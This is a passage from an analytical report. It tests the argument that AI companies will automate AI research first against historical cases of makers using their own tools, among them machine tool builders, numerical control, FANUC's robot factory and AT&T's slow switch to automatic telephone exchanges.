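# Industries that automated their own production work first: the historical precedents and what they suggest about AI companies

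## The claim and how a precedent can test it

One argument for short artificial intelligence (AI) timelines (forecasts that AI able to do most human intellectual work will arrive within a few years) is that the producers of a powerful tool apply it to their own work before anyone else does. If so, AI companies will automate AI research early, and better AI will then arrive sooner. Some firms can use the tools they sell. A builder of lathes needs lathes to cut the parts of its next model, and a company that sells programming software employs programmers. Similarly, the companies that train the most capable AI models employ people who spend much of their day writing code and running experiments, and the models can do more and more of that work. The premise about producers is a historical one, so we can test it against earlier technologies.

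In this report, a maker is a firm or industry that produces and supplies a tool or technology. Self-use means a maker using its own tool in its own production or design work. An AI company is a firm that trains frontier AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

### The argument, step by step

A company that makes a tool knows better than any customer what the tool can do and where it fails. It has a working version before anyone can buy one, pays only what the tool costs to build and run, and needs no outside permission to use it. If the tool does not quite fit the job, the maker can change it, while a customer has to change the job or wait for the next release. Makers should therefore have a short adoption lag, which is the time between a tool's first working version and its routine use in a given firm or industry. So they automate their own work early. AI companies make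 a tool that can do programming and research, so they will automate AI research before most other work.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this argument about AI companies in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024). He writes that AI research is a job their researchers "just, well, know really well", so it is natural for them to train models to be good at it, and that competition gives them a large incentive to do so. Daniel Paleka writes in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) that "Every serious AI lab wants to automate themselves." His reasons concern a company's ability to alter the tool. A company knows which parts of its research are slow and can train a model for exactly those parts. It can also record what its researchers type and train models to imitate them, which few customers could do.

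In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He guessed that actual deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% to over 95% of economic tasks, because of ordinary delays, resistance from workers and organisations, and caution. Within AI research, he expected AI to be used fairly soon after it became able to do the work, since regulation would matter less there and the companies would want to use it.

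In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described what slows adoption by customers. A large firm that wants the programming tool Claude Code has to take it through legal review, security and compliance, persuade its leaders to spend the money, and then plan a roll-out to perhaps 3,000 developers. But individual developers and young startups are customers too, and Amodei said they adopt such tools many months before large enterprises do. Being small and free of these procedures may therefore explain a good part of the early adoption that the argument attributes to making the tool.

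The steps about cost and permission are weaker than they look. A maker gets its own tool at cost only when it has spare capacity. When demand exceeds supply, each unit it keeps costs it the revenue from a sale. AI companies are often in that position because they ration computing power between customers and their own experiments. As for permission, Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026) lists delays that arise within AI companies too, including legal approval of new models, safety testing, and the expense of energy and computing. Legal approval mostly delays public release, and a company can use a model internally before then. The expense of energy and computing applies to both internal use and public release.

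The argument also requires that the tool suit the maker's own work, though this premise usually goes unstated. A manufacturer of combine harvesters has every advantage listed above, but it can't use the machines in its own work because it doesn't harvest grain. AI companies clearly do meet this condition. As Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) points out, the software side of AI development consists entirely of virtual tasks, with plenty of data online and the experts already on the payroll. But if AI research is easy to automate because it happens on computers, it might be automated early no matter who made the tool. To learn from precedent what being the maker contributes, we have to compare makers with other firms doing the same kind of work, such as programmers at an AI company with programmers at a bank rather than with nurses.

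Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute the last step in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argue that even AI research requires long-term planning, judgement about what to try, and sustained work with a computer, and that AI will acquire these abilities later than abstract reasoning. By the time AI can do much of a researcher's job, they expect it to be able to do many other desk jobs already. The forum post *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* responds with several reasons why AI research might still be automated early. If the first automated workers are expensive to run, firms will use them where salaries are highest. Unlike surgery, research also tolerates failed attempts, since the best ideas matter more than the number of bad ones. And the prediction may be self-fulfilling, because AI companies have some freedom to choose what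 they automate first. A short post, *AI development as the first fully-automated job*, adds that workers elsewhere may stall when asked to help automate their own skills, while AI developers accept the risk.

Erdil and Barnett's objection concerns the order in which AI acquires abilities. History offers little evidence about that order, but it does offer some about what makers do once a tool works. The maker's advantage could be real even if AI mastered accountancy before research.

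### Three claims that travel together

"AI companies will automate AI research first" can mean at least three things. The adoption claim is that makers adopt their own tool early. The labour claim is that the tool then replaces most of the human work. The pace claim is that the next generation of the tool arrives sooner as a result. People often treat evidence for the adoption claim as evidence for all three.

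Few dispute the adoption claim for AI companies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at the leading firms. The labour claim is harder to judge, partly because the popular measures are poor. When Amodei said that models were almost there for software engineering, Patel asked by what measure. He objected to counting the lines of code that AI writes, because compilers (programs that translate human-readable code into machine instructions) already write all the lines of software. By that measure, programmers automated their work decades ago. Amodei agreed and laid out a spectrum. Models might first write 90% of the lines of code, which he called a very weak criterion, and then all of them. They might then do 90% of an engineer's tasks from beginning to end, including setting up test environments and writing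 memos, and later all of today's tasks. Demand for engineers would fall by 90% only some way beyond that.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the claims can lie. Suppose a tool speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest as it was. The new total time, as a fraction of the old, is

T = (1 − p) + p/s.

Suppose a manufacturer's 100 designers need twelve months to develop each new model, and the company gives them a tool that does 60% of their work ten times faster. That part of the work now takes 6% of the original time and the rest still takes 40%, so the total falls only to 46%. The designers are a little more than twice as fast, and 87% of the remaining time goes on steps the tool does not speed up. Each of these steps is a bottleneck, meaning that it limits the speed of the whole process because nobody has automated it.

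| Share of work the tool speeds up | Total time if the tool is ten times faster | Total time if the tool is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 80% |
| 60% | 46% | 40% |
| 90% | 19% | 10% |

In the top row, four-fifths of the labour remains even if every designer uses the tool every day from the week it first works, which would fully satisfy the adoption claim. In the middle row, just over half of the hours are gone, so the labour claim arguably holds, though barely. The pace then depends on how the firm uses the saving. If it keeps all 100 designers and can divide the work among them as before, the next model is ready in five and a half months. If it keeps 46 and dismisses the others, the next model takes twelve months, as it did before the tool existed. If each model also needs a year of factory preparation and customer trials after the design is finished, a cycle of 24 months shrinks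 only to seventeen and a half, even with all 100 designers.

Computer engineers know this calculation as Amdahl's law, and people who expect rapid automation of AI research accept it. Aschenbrenner concedes that if AI automates 70% of the work, the remaining 30% soon becomes the limit. The formula then caps the overall speedup at about 3.3 times. Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times as fast. The formula allows at most 1.25 and 1.67, but it assumes a fixed mix of tasks. Davidson's slightly higher figures are possible if researchers can do more of the automated tasks and fewer of the others.

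AI companies could automate large parts of their research and engineering and speed up progress by a little or a lot. Dean Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) takes it for granted that they are doing this. Starting from gains in algorithmic efficiency of 400% a year, Ball considers outcomes from 480%, a fifth faster, to 4,000%, ten times faster, though he thinks the top of that range unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also warns that an eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

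The pace claim rests on a feedback loop in which a better tool helps its makers build the next, better one. Every such loop has a delay. Forethought puts the main delay for AI software at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model, while a loop that depends on building new chip factories takes years to complete. People have long disputed whether such loops speed up or slow down.

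### What counts as self-use

Two things resemble self-use but would distort the record if counted as examples of it. The first is user innovation, in which a firm invents a tool because it needs one to make something else. A bakery that builds its own dough-dividing machine because no supplier offers one is the first to use the machine, but its business is selling bread. This example shows that need drives invention, but not how quickly a firm that sells machines will adopt them. If anything, it counts against the argument, since the first user of the new tool is a firm that would ordinarily be a customer.

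The line is not always sharp. Amodei said in the interview with Patel that Claude Code began as an internal tool. Early in 2025 he judged that models could non-trivially speed up an AI company's own research, and he encouraged staff to experiment. Use spread quickly inside Anthropic before the company decided to sell the product. Anthropic was already selling the underlying models, so this is self-use of the model, but the program built around it started out much like the bakery's machine. A workable rule is to ask what the firm sold when it first used the tool.

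The other lookalike is testing. Software firms call it dogfooding when they use their own product at work, usually to find its faults before customers do. A firm can do this with a product that saves it no labour, and may even accept slower work to get the bug reports. Amodei mentions both motives, saying that Anthropic's programmers gave fast feedback on Claude Code and that the tool made them more productive. To tell the two apart in an older case, it helps to check whether the hours spent on the job fell and whether the firm kept using the product once it no longer needed the reports.

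### Four questions for every case

To establish who used a tool first, it helps to compare its maker with the earliest outside firm that did similar work, for the reason given above about programmers and nurses. The answer also depends on whether "the maker" means one firm or a whole industry, because some firm in an industry is much more likely to have used its own tool early than any particular firm is.

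The test of the labour claim is how much of the maker's own work the tool took over. This should be measured in hours or tasks, because counts of output mislead, as lines of code do. The surviving records are often too thin to give a percentage, but they may still show which steps people kept doing by hand.

The time a firm took to adopt its own tool matters, as well as whether it did so before its customers. If the firm needed twenty years to put the tool into routine use and its customers needed thirty, the firm was first, but its example would give no support to a forecast of change within a few years. The starting date needs care because a laboratory demonstration can come long before a version fit for daily work.

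The hardest of the four questions to answer is whether the maker's progress then sped up, because growing firms also hire people and spend more, and either can shorten the time between generations. One check is to compare the maker with its rivals. Patel told Amodei that if AI tools gave such large gains, the company with the best coding model should be pulling ahead, yet the leading companies kept changing places. In February 2026, Amodei replied that the total speed-up was perhaps 15 to 20%, and that six months earlier it had been about 5%, too little to notice. He added that competitors were using Anthropic's models too. A maker that sells its tool to rivals speeds them up along with itself, so comparing them can miss a gain they all share.

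### Which cases to look at

Relying on remembered examples can create severe selection bias, because the makers we remember using their own tools are the ones that succeeded. People tell stories about a compiler that translates its own source code, but rarely about a company that built a machine and kept doing its own work by hand. Suppose that 40 of 100 makers used their tool on their own work early, and the other 60 did so slowly or never. If half of the early automators left a story behind but only one in twenty of the others did, a historian would find 20 early automators and 3 others, and would conclude that 87% of makers automate their own work early, when the true figure is 40%.

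Firms also have a reason to say they use their own products, because it is good advertising. The companies that report the heaviest use of AI in their own work are selling AI. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* acknowledges that their optimism about automating research may be misguided or hype, but still counts it as modest evidence.

The remedy is to choose cases by whether a maker could have used its tool on its own work, before finding out whether it did. This brings in slow makers as well as quick ones. AT&T, for example, kept human operators connecting telephone calls for decades after automatic exchanges worked. A handful of cases chosen this way is still not a random sample, and it can't be used to estimate what fraction of makers move early. But a single slow maker is enough to refute the idea that makers always do, and researchers can check whether the specific things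 that held it back are also present in AI companies.

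## Machine tools, numerical control and industrial robots

A machine tool is a power-driven machine that cuts or shapes metal. Firms that build machine tools should find it easy to use them in their own production, because a machine tool consists mostly of parts that other machine tools can cut. The most common kind is the lathe, which spins a piece of metal while a cutting tool on a sliding carriage shaves it round. If the carriage advances a fixed distance at each turn, the tool cuts a screw thread. A lathe can therefore cut another lathe's spindle, its shafts and the long screw that drives its carriage. A workshop that also has a planer, which cuts flat surfaces, can make most of its next lathe on its own equipment.

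Machinists can use a lathe to build a more accurate one. A lathe passes the errors in its lead screw on to every thread it cuts, but a machinist can measure those errors, correct one screw by hand, and fit it to a new lathe. The new lathe then cuts more accurate threads without the handwork. This is a feedback loop, but the improvement comes from the machinist's measurements and corrections, and the old lathe only saves labour.

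Thomson (2010), in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, writes that American firms used virtually no machine tools in 1820. By 1930 the country's metalworking firms had about 1,050,000, including 300,000 lathes. Thomson studied this growth through the records of one leading maker and a large sample of patents. The maker's records alone would overstate how much toolmakers used their own machines.

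### Brown and Sharpe

Joseph Brown of Rhode Island tried to specialise in machine tools in the 1830s but found too few buyers. He made clocks instead, then precision instruments with his former apprentice Lucian Sharpe. In the late 1850s their company, Brown and Sharpe, began mass-producing sewing machines for another firm, Willcox and Gibbs. It started selling machine tools early in the Civil War and never gave up its other products, which at one time included hair clippers. Thomson traces four of Brown's inventions to problems in production.

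The turret lathe holds several cutting tools on a revolving head, so the operator can bring each to the metal in turn. Frederick Howe, who had invented turret lathes at an earlier gun factory, was running a rifle works in Providence during the war. He asked Brown to build his lathes for that works and for Brown and Sharpe's own sewing machine production. Brown added a head that turned by itself, and later a feed that advanced the metal bar without stopping the machine.

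Howe also noticed that workers still made twist drills by hand, and he asked Brown to mechanise the job. In response, Brown invented the universal milling machine. Milling machines cut with a rotating toothed wheel, and this one was versatile enough to suit the toolrooms where factories make and repair their own equipment. Brown's third invention, the formed cutter, was a milling cutter that workers could sharpen without changing its shape.

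The universal grinding machine followed in the mid-1870s. Henry Leland, who headed the sewing machine department, persuaded Brown that a machine that could grind both straight and tapered parts would sell widely. Leland then made Brown's design heavier and more rigid.

Brown and Sharpe used and sold all four inventions, but the need to build machine tools seldom prompted them. According to Thomson, sewing machine production informed most of the firm's major machine tool innovations, and two of the four began with a request from the manager of a rifle factory. Judged by what the firm sold when it first used each tool, the turret lathe is close to user innovation, because Brown and Sharpe then made sewing machines and instruments and was only just entering the machine tool trade. The grinder is a better example of self-use because the firm had by then sold machine tools for over a decade, though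 Leland's department made sewing machines.

The company shipped an average of 54 machine tools a year in the 1860s, 78 in the 1870s, 288 in the 1880s and 904 in the 1890s. Better tools in its own workshops may have helped, but demand was also rising across American industry, and the firm had built a network of sales agents. Exports reached 45% of units shipped in the late 1890s. Thomson gives no figures for the hours that the new machines saved inside the firm, so we can't tell from this case how much of its labour they replaced.

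There is also little sign that invention at the firm kept speeding up. Brown and Sharpe acquired five patents from its own people in the 1860s and five more in the 1870s. The number rose to 59 in the first decade of the twentieth century, then fell to 25 and 28 in the next two. Patents are a crude measure, since one important invention can matter more than dozens of small ones. Still, if better tools had kept making invention faster, the number of patents per decade should not have fallen by more than half.

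Few machine tool firms made every type of machine they needed, so they bought from one another, and part of the benefit of a firm's machines went to its competitors. By the mid-1860s two leading Philadelphia builders, Sellers and Bement, had each bought Brown and Sharpe's universal milling machine. In 1902 Brown and Sharpe sold 118 machines to 41 other American machine tool firms, about 8% of its domestic sales. Much of the industry's use of its own tools therefore consisted of firms using machines built by rivals, as when a lathe builder cut its gears on a competitor's machine.

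Knowledge also spread through workers who left. Of 106 prominent Brown and Sharpe workers whom Thomson could identify, almost 70% moved to other firms or founded their own. The 106 received 872 patents after joining Brown and Sharpe, which used only about a fifth of them. Charles Norton, who had developed its grinding machines, left to build heavier ones for the car industry. One of these machines reportedly took 15 minutes to do crankshaft work that had taken skilled workers five hours by hand. Comparing Brown and Sharpe with its rivals would therefore understate how much its tools sped up progress, just as such comparisons mislead when an AI company sells its model to competitors.

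### The lathe patents

Brown and Sharpe made less than 3% of the country's machine tools in 1900, so its practices may not have been typical. To look beyond the company, Thomson collected 773 patents for metalworking lathes granted to US residents. The sample covers every year from 1836 to 1865 and the first two years of each later decade up to 1921. Because the Patent Office spreads machine tools across about a dozen classes, Thomson searched selected parts of three classes and read each patent to confirm that it concerned a metalworking lathe.

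Thomson then used city directories, trade journals and similar records to identify the firms that the inventors owned, worked for or assigned their patents to. For just over half of the patents, Thomson could tell whether the firm sold machine tools. Of these patents, 42% belonged to firms that did not sell machine tools but used lathes to make other products, such as guns, screws, watches or harvesters.

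Thomson calls this "self-usage", which is confusing here, because it is user innovation and not self-use by a maker.

The balance changed as specialised builders appeared.

| Period | Share of lathe patents with known use that went to machine tool firms |
|---|---|
| 1846–1865 | 26% |
| 1870–1881 | 46% |
| 1890–1901 | 66% |
| 1910–1921 | 69% |

In the first of these periods, almost three-quarters of the patents went to users, as did all of the few patents with known use before 1845. Users came first largely because hardly anyone else made machine tools. Robertson (1966), in *Changing Production of Metalworking Machinery, 1860–1920*, describes machine tools as a "peel-off" industry, one that separated gradually from the industries it served. Early manufacturers often had little choice but to make their own tools, and Robertson dates a distinct machine tool industry only to about 1880. Even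 after that, many Cincinnati firms ordered one lathe from a good builder and then copied it for their own use. Chipmakers later built some of their own production equipment too.

The percentages have two weaknesses. A patent counts as having a known use if its owner was in a position to use it, whether or not the owner ever did. And when a machine tool firm owned the patent, Thomson assumed that the firm put the invention into a product for sale, and did not count whether it also used the invention in its own workshop. So the 69% is evidence that invention moved from users to makers, but it does not measure how often firms used their own inventions.

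The patents suggest that making machine tools helped people invent them. Between 1900 and 1921, the four leading machine tool states (Ohio, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Connecticut) had 29% of the country's machinery workers and 59% of its machine tool workers, and they produced 44% of its lathe patents. Thomson infers that inventors learned from making tools as well as from using them. Makers may therefore have known more about their tools than their customers did. The argument about AI companies relies partly on this advantage, but companies that know more about a tool won't necessarily use it early.

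### From guns to sewing machines, bicycles and cars

Users also strongly influenced which tools the makers improved. Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, attributes the spread of methods between industries to what he calls technological convergence, in which industries with unrelated products faced the same problems in cutting metal. Guns and sewing machines have different uses, but both need large numbers of small, accurate metal parts. A machine tool builder that had solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to the next. Rosenberg cites Karl Marx's remark that steam engines existed before any workers made them as their sole occupation.

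Early machine production methods came from gun makers. By 1880, milling machines made up at least a quarter of the machines in some arms factories. Sewing machine makers adopted the gun makers' method of forging parts between shaped dies as early as 1856. The manufacturer Albert Pope produced his first Columbia bicycles in 1878 in a corner of a sewing machine plant in Hartford, Connecticut, and England's earliest bicycles also came from a sewing machine factory. Bicycles needed hard, perfectly round ball bearings, which only grinding could produce. When demand for bicycles fell, many of their makers turned to cars, and after 1900 the car industry bought 25 to 30% of all machine tools.

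Some users went on to become suppliers. While evaluating steels for Bethlehem Steel's machine shops, Frederick Taylor developed alloys for cutting tools that could make heavier cuts at double the speed. Bethlehem began selling the tool steel, and machine tool builders then spent years redesigning their machines to withstand the higher speeds. Similarly, General Electric designed machine tools to run on its own electric motors.

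Better machine tools often began with a customer's problem, and the maker's own production was one of many uses for them. By the early twentieth century, the builders had become specialists who did most of the inventing. If making a machine leads a company to use it early in its own production, these builders should have been early to adopt the next large change in machine tools.

### Numerical control

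A numerically controlled machine tool follows coded instructions, originally holes punched in a tape. Motors move the cutter and the workpiece according to the code, and a feedback mechanism corrects or stops the movement when it departs from the instructions. Earlier automatic machines could repeat one job thousands of times but had to be laboriously reset for a different one. With numerical control, a worker changes the job by changing the tape. Carlsson (1983), in *The Development and Use of Machine Tools in Historical Perspective*, points out that this brought automation to small batches and complicated parts, which had been the work of skilled machinists.

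Machine tool builders themselves also make complicated parts in small batches, so numerical control suited them much better than mass production. Duke and Brand (1981), in *Cyclical behavior of productivity in the machine tool industry*, note that builders could seldom use in their own work the mass production that their machines made possible for customers.

The idea for numerical control, however, came from someone thinking about how to make aircraft, not milling machines. In 1948 the engineer and industrialist John Parsons saw the drawings for a Lockheed aeroplane whose wings needed a new kind of part. Instead of riveting a metal skin to ribs, the manufacturer would mill the stiffened structure out of thick slabs of aluminium. Cutting too deep or in the wrong place would ruin an expensive piece.

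A chronology in *A Survey of SPS 1976 PRC* lists the next steps. Parsons's company hired the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1949 to develop a prototype, and the US Air Force took over as the main sponsor in 1951. MIT demonstrated a modified milling machine in 1952 and offered its results free to interested companies the following year. The first commercial machines appeared at a trade show in 1955, and the Air Force placed its first orders that year. Max Brown writes in an account of early numerical control at the aircraft company Northrop that aircraft firms began installing their allotted machines in 1957. Northrop received three milling machines from the builder Kearney & Trecker, with controls by the electronics company Bendix, in late 1957 or early 1958.

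Some machine tool builders adopted numerical control at least as early as the aircraft firms. Duke and Brand, economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, date its first use in making machine tools to the mid-1950s, within a few years of the prototype. The adoption claim therefore passes its first test at the industry level, although a handful of builders is enough to pass it.

But Air Force money drove most of the buying. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), a history first published in the 1980s, argues that the Air Force created the market. It bought the machines for its contractors and paid for training, maintenance and programming. It also expected firms seeking defence contracts to have modern equipment. Large contractors expected the same of their suppliers and sometimes sent them punched cards instead of drawings, so small workshops without numerical control could no longer bid.

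The early machines were hard to use even with this help. In 1959 they stood idle about 80% of the time, partly because they broke down and partly because factories could not prepare enough tapes to keep them running. A programming mistake could wreck a machine. Edward Miller of the telephone equipment maker Western Electric said that numerical control "makes errors with greater authority than anything we are accustomed to". Skilled operators had adjusted for worn cutters and uneven metal, but nobody had written down how they did it, and the tapes contained none of that knowledge.

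Machine tool builders also had less of an advantage in adopting numerical control than their name implies. They knew the tools better than anyone else, but electronics firms made many of the controls, and when something failed each side blamed the other. A builder that installed numerical control in its own workshop had to learn electronics and programming much as its customers did.

Noble was a critic of automation who thought managers wanted control over their workers as much as lower costs. His account of why smaller firms held back agrees with less partisan ones. Duke and Brand write that the technology had to become cheaper before smaller machine tool firms would adopt it. Ralph Cross, a machine tool builder whom Noble quotes, blamed the Air Force projects for giving customers the impression that all such machines were complicated and expensive.

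The pattern was similar in Europe. *The Diffusion of New Technology* (Ray, 1969) estimated that aerospace firms and their suppliers had about three-quarters of France's numerically controlled machines in 1967 and about half of Britain's. In Britain, firms with more than 1,500 employees owned 85% of the machines in the survey. Most American machine tool builders were small.

A trade survey in 1976–78 found that nearly 4% of the machine tools in the American machine tool industry had numerical control, compared with 2% in metalworking as a whole. But the average includes mass producers, who had less need of a machine designed for short runs. If small-batch manufacturers of pumps or printing presses also had 4%, the kind of work the builders did would explain their whole lead. The published comparison doesn't show whether the builders used more numerical control because of that work or because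 they made the machines. Aerospace was the most conspicuous user among the other industries that made complicated parts in modest numbers, but it had the Air Force to pay for the technology.

The 4% is also very low for an industry using its own technology more than two decades after it became available. The figure understates the machines' importance, because each could do the work of several ordinary tools, and Duke and Brand expected them to account for a much larger share of the industry's capacity. Even so, most of the equipment was conventional, and about 40% of the industry's machine tools were more than 20 years old, compared with 34% in metalworking generally.

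Money explains much of this. Orders for machine tools rose and fell sharply with the business cycle, and builders were reluctant to buy equipment that might stand idle in the next slump. In 1977 firms making metal-cutting machine tools invested only 52% as much per employee in plant and equipment as the average American manufacturer. A builder had to tie up capital in every machine it kept and buy the types it didn't make, so equipping its own shop was not as cheap as the argument about makers assumes.

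### What numerical control did for its makers

Duke and Brand cite a study of more than 350 companies in which numerical control reduced machining time by 35 to 50%. Yet output per hour in the machine tool industry, which built the machines, grew by only 1.1% a year between 1958 and 1980, compared with 2.8% in manufacturing as a whole. The industry's productivity was lower in 1980 than in 1966.

The formula from the previous section helps to explain how both can be true. Suppose numerically controlled machines take over, over twenty years, jobs that used to account for 20% of a builder's machining hours, and do them in half the time. Total machining time falls by 10%, equivalent to a productivity gain of only about half a percent a year in machining alone. Fitting, assembly, inspection and design take as long as before. The 20% is invented, but Duke and Brand's remark on capacity would suggest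 roughly that kind of share, several times the 4% of machines.

Slumps held productivity down more than any fault in the technology did. When orders fell, machine tool builders kept skilled workers because they would be hard to replace, so output dropped faster than hours. The industry's record is therefore a poor measure of what numerical control could do. A later study, *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, found that the industries most exposed to computer-controlled tools between 1970 and 2010 raised output per worker and cut production jobs.

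The labour claim fails for the makers in this period. In 1978 nearly a third of workers in the wider metalworking machinery industry were skilled craft workers, well above the share in manufacturing as a whole. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the share to be almost unchanged in 1990, at 31%. Builders made small numbers of complicated machines, often to a customer's specification, and people still did much of the work that varied between orders.

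The pace claim has little support either. Numerically controlled machines improved greatly, but the largest gains came from electronics. Replacing electric relays with transistors and then integrated circuits cut the number of control components by up to 90% and the wiring by up to 80%. The controls became cheaper, and people with less training could program the machines. A builder that never used numerical control in its own workshop could have bought the same components. Better machine tools still helped to make better machine tools, but the main limit on progress was now the electronics, which machine tools did not make.

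Drawing offices also began using computers to redraw designs after each correction, which engineers and their assistants had done by hand. Duke and Brand report that this raised designers' productivity fourfold. That is a larger gain than the 35 to 50% cut in machining time, which at most doubles the speed of the work, and it came from a tool that the machine tool industry had adopted from outside.

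Measured by the number of machines, numerical control spread slowly into the 1980s. *CIM Diffusion* (Tchijov, 1987) puts the numerically controlled share of machine tools in American metalworking at 4.7% in 1983, some thirty years after the MIT demonstration. By the mid-1980s, numerically controlled models made up about 6% of the machine tools that American builders produced but 45% of their value. The builders depended on the technology for their sales long before metalworking shops, including their own, used it for most of their work.

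### Robots that help build robots

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that moves parts or tools. The American inventor George Devol applied for a patent on a programmable machine for moving objects in 1954. He and the engineer Joseph Engelberger turned it into the Unimate, which their company, Unimation, sold. The first one went to a customer, General Motors, which put it to work in 1961 at a plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot metal castings out of a die-casting machine.

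General Motors had hot, dangerous and nearly identical work for the robot to do, and as a large car company it could keep the robot busy on every shift. Unimation was a young firm building a few machines, and would have had little repetitive work of that kind. Despite the advantages of being the maker, it lacked a production process that suited its own product. By the end of the decade, General Motors had also placed large orders for robots to weld car bodies on its production lines.

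The Japanese company FANUC came to robots from numerical control. It began in the 1950s as the numerical control business of the electronics firm Fujitsu and became a separate company in 1972. When it built its first robot in 1974, it already ran workshops full of numerically controlled machine tools that workers had to load and unload. It used the robot in its own factory and began selling robots about three years later. FANUC started using robots thirteen years after General Motors did, but it used its own robot before its customers could.

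By 1981 FANUC had a plant near Mount Fuji where robots and numerically controlled machines made parts for more robots. Its roughly 100 workers produced about 100 robots a month, along with other machines. At night the machining section ran with almost nobody present. During the day people assembled the parts, which required more dexterity than the robots had. FANUC took about seven years to go from its first robot to a factory of this kind, much less time than the machine tool builders had needed to reach 4%.

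Press reports from the early 2000s put output at about 50 robots a day and described sections of the factory that could run for up to 30 days without supervision. By then robots also did some of the assembly. Growing demand accounts for much of this fifteenfold increase, since FANUC needed buyers for the extra robots. The automated plant allowed FANUC to expand without hiring in proportion, so the labour claim holds better here than anywhere else in the history of machine tools. But FANUC's robots built what its engineers had designed. They could reduce the cost and production time of each robot, while the time needed to design a new model still depended mainly on the engineers.

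In November 1981, Duke and Brand thought that American machine tool builders could make the equipment for an unmanned factory but could not afford to use it, because idle time on such a complex system would be too expensive. FANUC was already machining parts overnight with almost no one in the building. It made standard products in large numbers and could keep its machines running, while a typical American builder made small batches to order and could not predict how long the next slump would last.

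## Telephone switching at AT&T

AT&T did not have the unsteady orders and shortage of money that held back the machine tool builders. For most of the twentieth century it ran most of the American telephone network through the Bell System, a group of regional telephone companies it controlled, and its subsidiary Western Electric made their equipment. By the 1920s AT&T was the country's largest employer, and more than half of its workers were operators, who connected calls by hand. Machines were already connecting calls for paying customers in 1892, but AT&T did not replace its last manual exchange until 1978.

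Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, point out that the usual reasons for slow adoption don't apply to AT&T. The company could raise capital and spread its costs over millions of customers. Its engineers followed automatic switching closely, and its own factories could build switches to suit its needs. AT&T therefore had most of the advantages that makers of a technology are supposed to have in adopting it.

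### What operators did

To make a call, a customer lifted the receiver, which lit a lamp on a switchboard at the local exchange. An operator, usually a young woman, plugged in a cord to answer and asked for the number. In a small town she could plug the other end into the right line and ring it. In a city with several exchanges she usually passed the call to a second operator, who completed it. At busy times the first operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and the second 800 to 1,000. The first operator also timed the call, watched for its end and wrote the billing ticket.

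Other operators handled long-distance calls, looked up numbers and helped callers who had dialled or asked for the wrong number. In the early decades, according to Price's *Goodbye, Operator* (2019), operators also tracked down people who were away from their telephones, took messages, made wake-up calls and summoned the police or a doctor.

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889. In later versions, the caller turned a dial, which sent a burst of electrical pulses for each digit. For the number 472, four pulses moved a selector at the exchange to the lines beginning with 4, seven pulses moved the next selector to those beginning with 47, and two more picked out the line. The switch took over the operator's work of finding and connecting the line, while the caller took over entering the number. With no operator on the line, the telephone company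 needed another way to answer questions, deal with mistakes and record charges.

### From La Porte to Santa Catalina

The first automatic exchange, which opened in La Porte, Indiana, in November 1892, was crude. Each telephone needed five wires to the exchange, and callers pressed a button repeatedly for each digit and then turned a crank to ring (Conklin, 2008, *Why the Bell System Opposed the Automatic Dial Telephone, Part I*). The dial replaced the buttons in 1896.

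After Bell's original patents expired in 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies entered the business, and some bought Strowger's equipment. By about 1910, some 300,000 of the roughly 7.6 million telephones in the United States were automatic, or around 4%. Price compares the 300,000 with more than 11 million subscribers, but that total matches Conklin's figure for the whole world.

Buckley, a New Zealand government engineer who toured American and European exchanges in 1911, found that independents owned all the automatic telephones in America. In *Telegraph and Telephone Matters in America and Europe*, Buckley (1912) counts about ninety cities with automatic service, with an average of over 3,000 automatic telephones each. Los Angeles and Chicago had far more, so the technology was not confined to the small towns and rural areas that Price emphasises. But more than nine in ten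 of the independents' roughly four million telephones were still manual. AT&T adopted automatic switching later than its quickest rivals, but most of its rivals were also slow to adopt it.

AT&T had begun studying automatic systems by 1900. Its early trials produced no worthwhile savings, and in 1910 its chief engineer, John Carty, told a conference of European telephone administrations that automatic service was unsuitable. He preferred a semi-automatic system, in which the customer told an operator the number and the operator entered it into a machine. That November, Western Electric put one into service for its own building in New York, where it ran well on 450 lines. Western Electric was using its own technology, but on a tiny scale and mainly as a test.

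In 1917 AT&T began advising its regional companies to install automatic switching in large cities. Customers in Norfolk, Virginia, received the first Bell dial telephones in November 1919. Price dates the first fully automated Bell office to 10 December 1921 and the first in a large city to 1922. The Bell figures below for 1915 and 1920 come from Purple Motes' *upgrading U.S. telephone network technology* (2010), and the later ones come from Feigenbaum and Gross.

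| Year | Share of Bell telephones with automatic switching |
|---|---|
| 1915 | 0% |
| 1920 | 2% |
| 1930 | 32% |
| 1940 | 60% |
| 1978 | 100% |

The Depression and wartime limits on copper interrupted the programme, but neither lasted long enough to explain why it took six decades. The last Bell exchange to convert served about 2,000 people on Santa Catalina Island, off California. Rinehart (2024), in *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, reports that the country's last manual switchboard, in a farming town near Fresno, was in use until 1991.

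### Why AT&T could not just replace the operator

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the first thirty years of delay largely to interdependence between tasks. AT&T had designed almost everything else in its business around an operator connecting each call. A machine that only connected calls would have left many other jobs undone.

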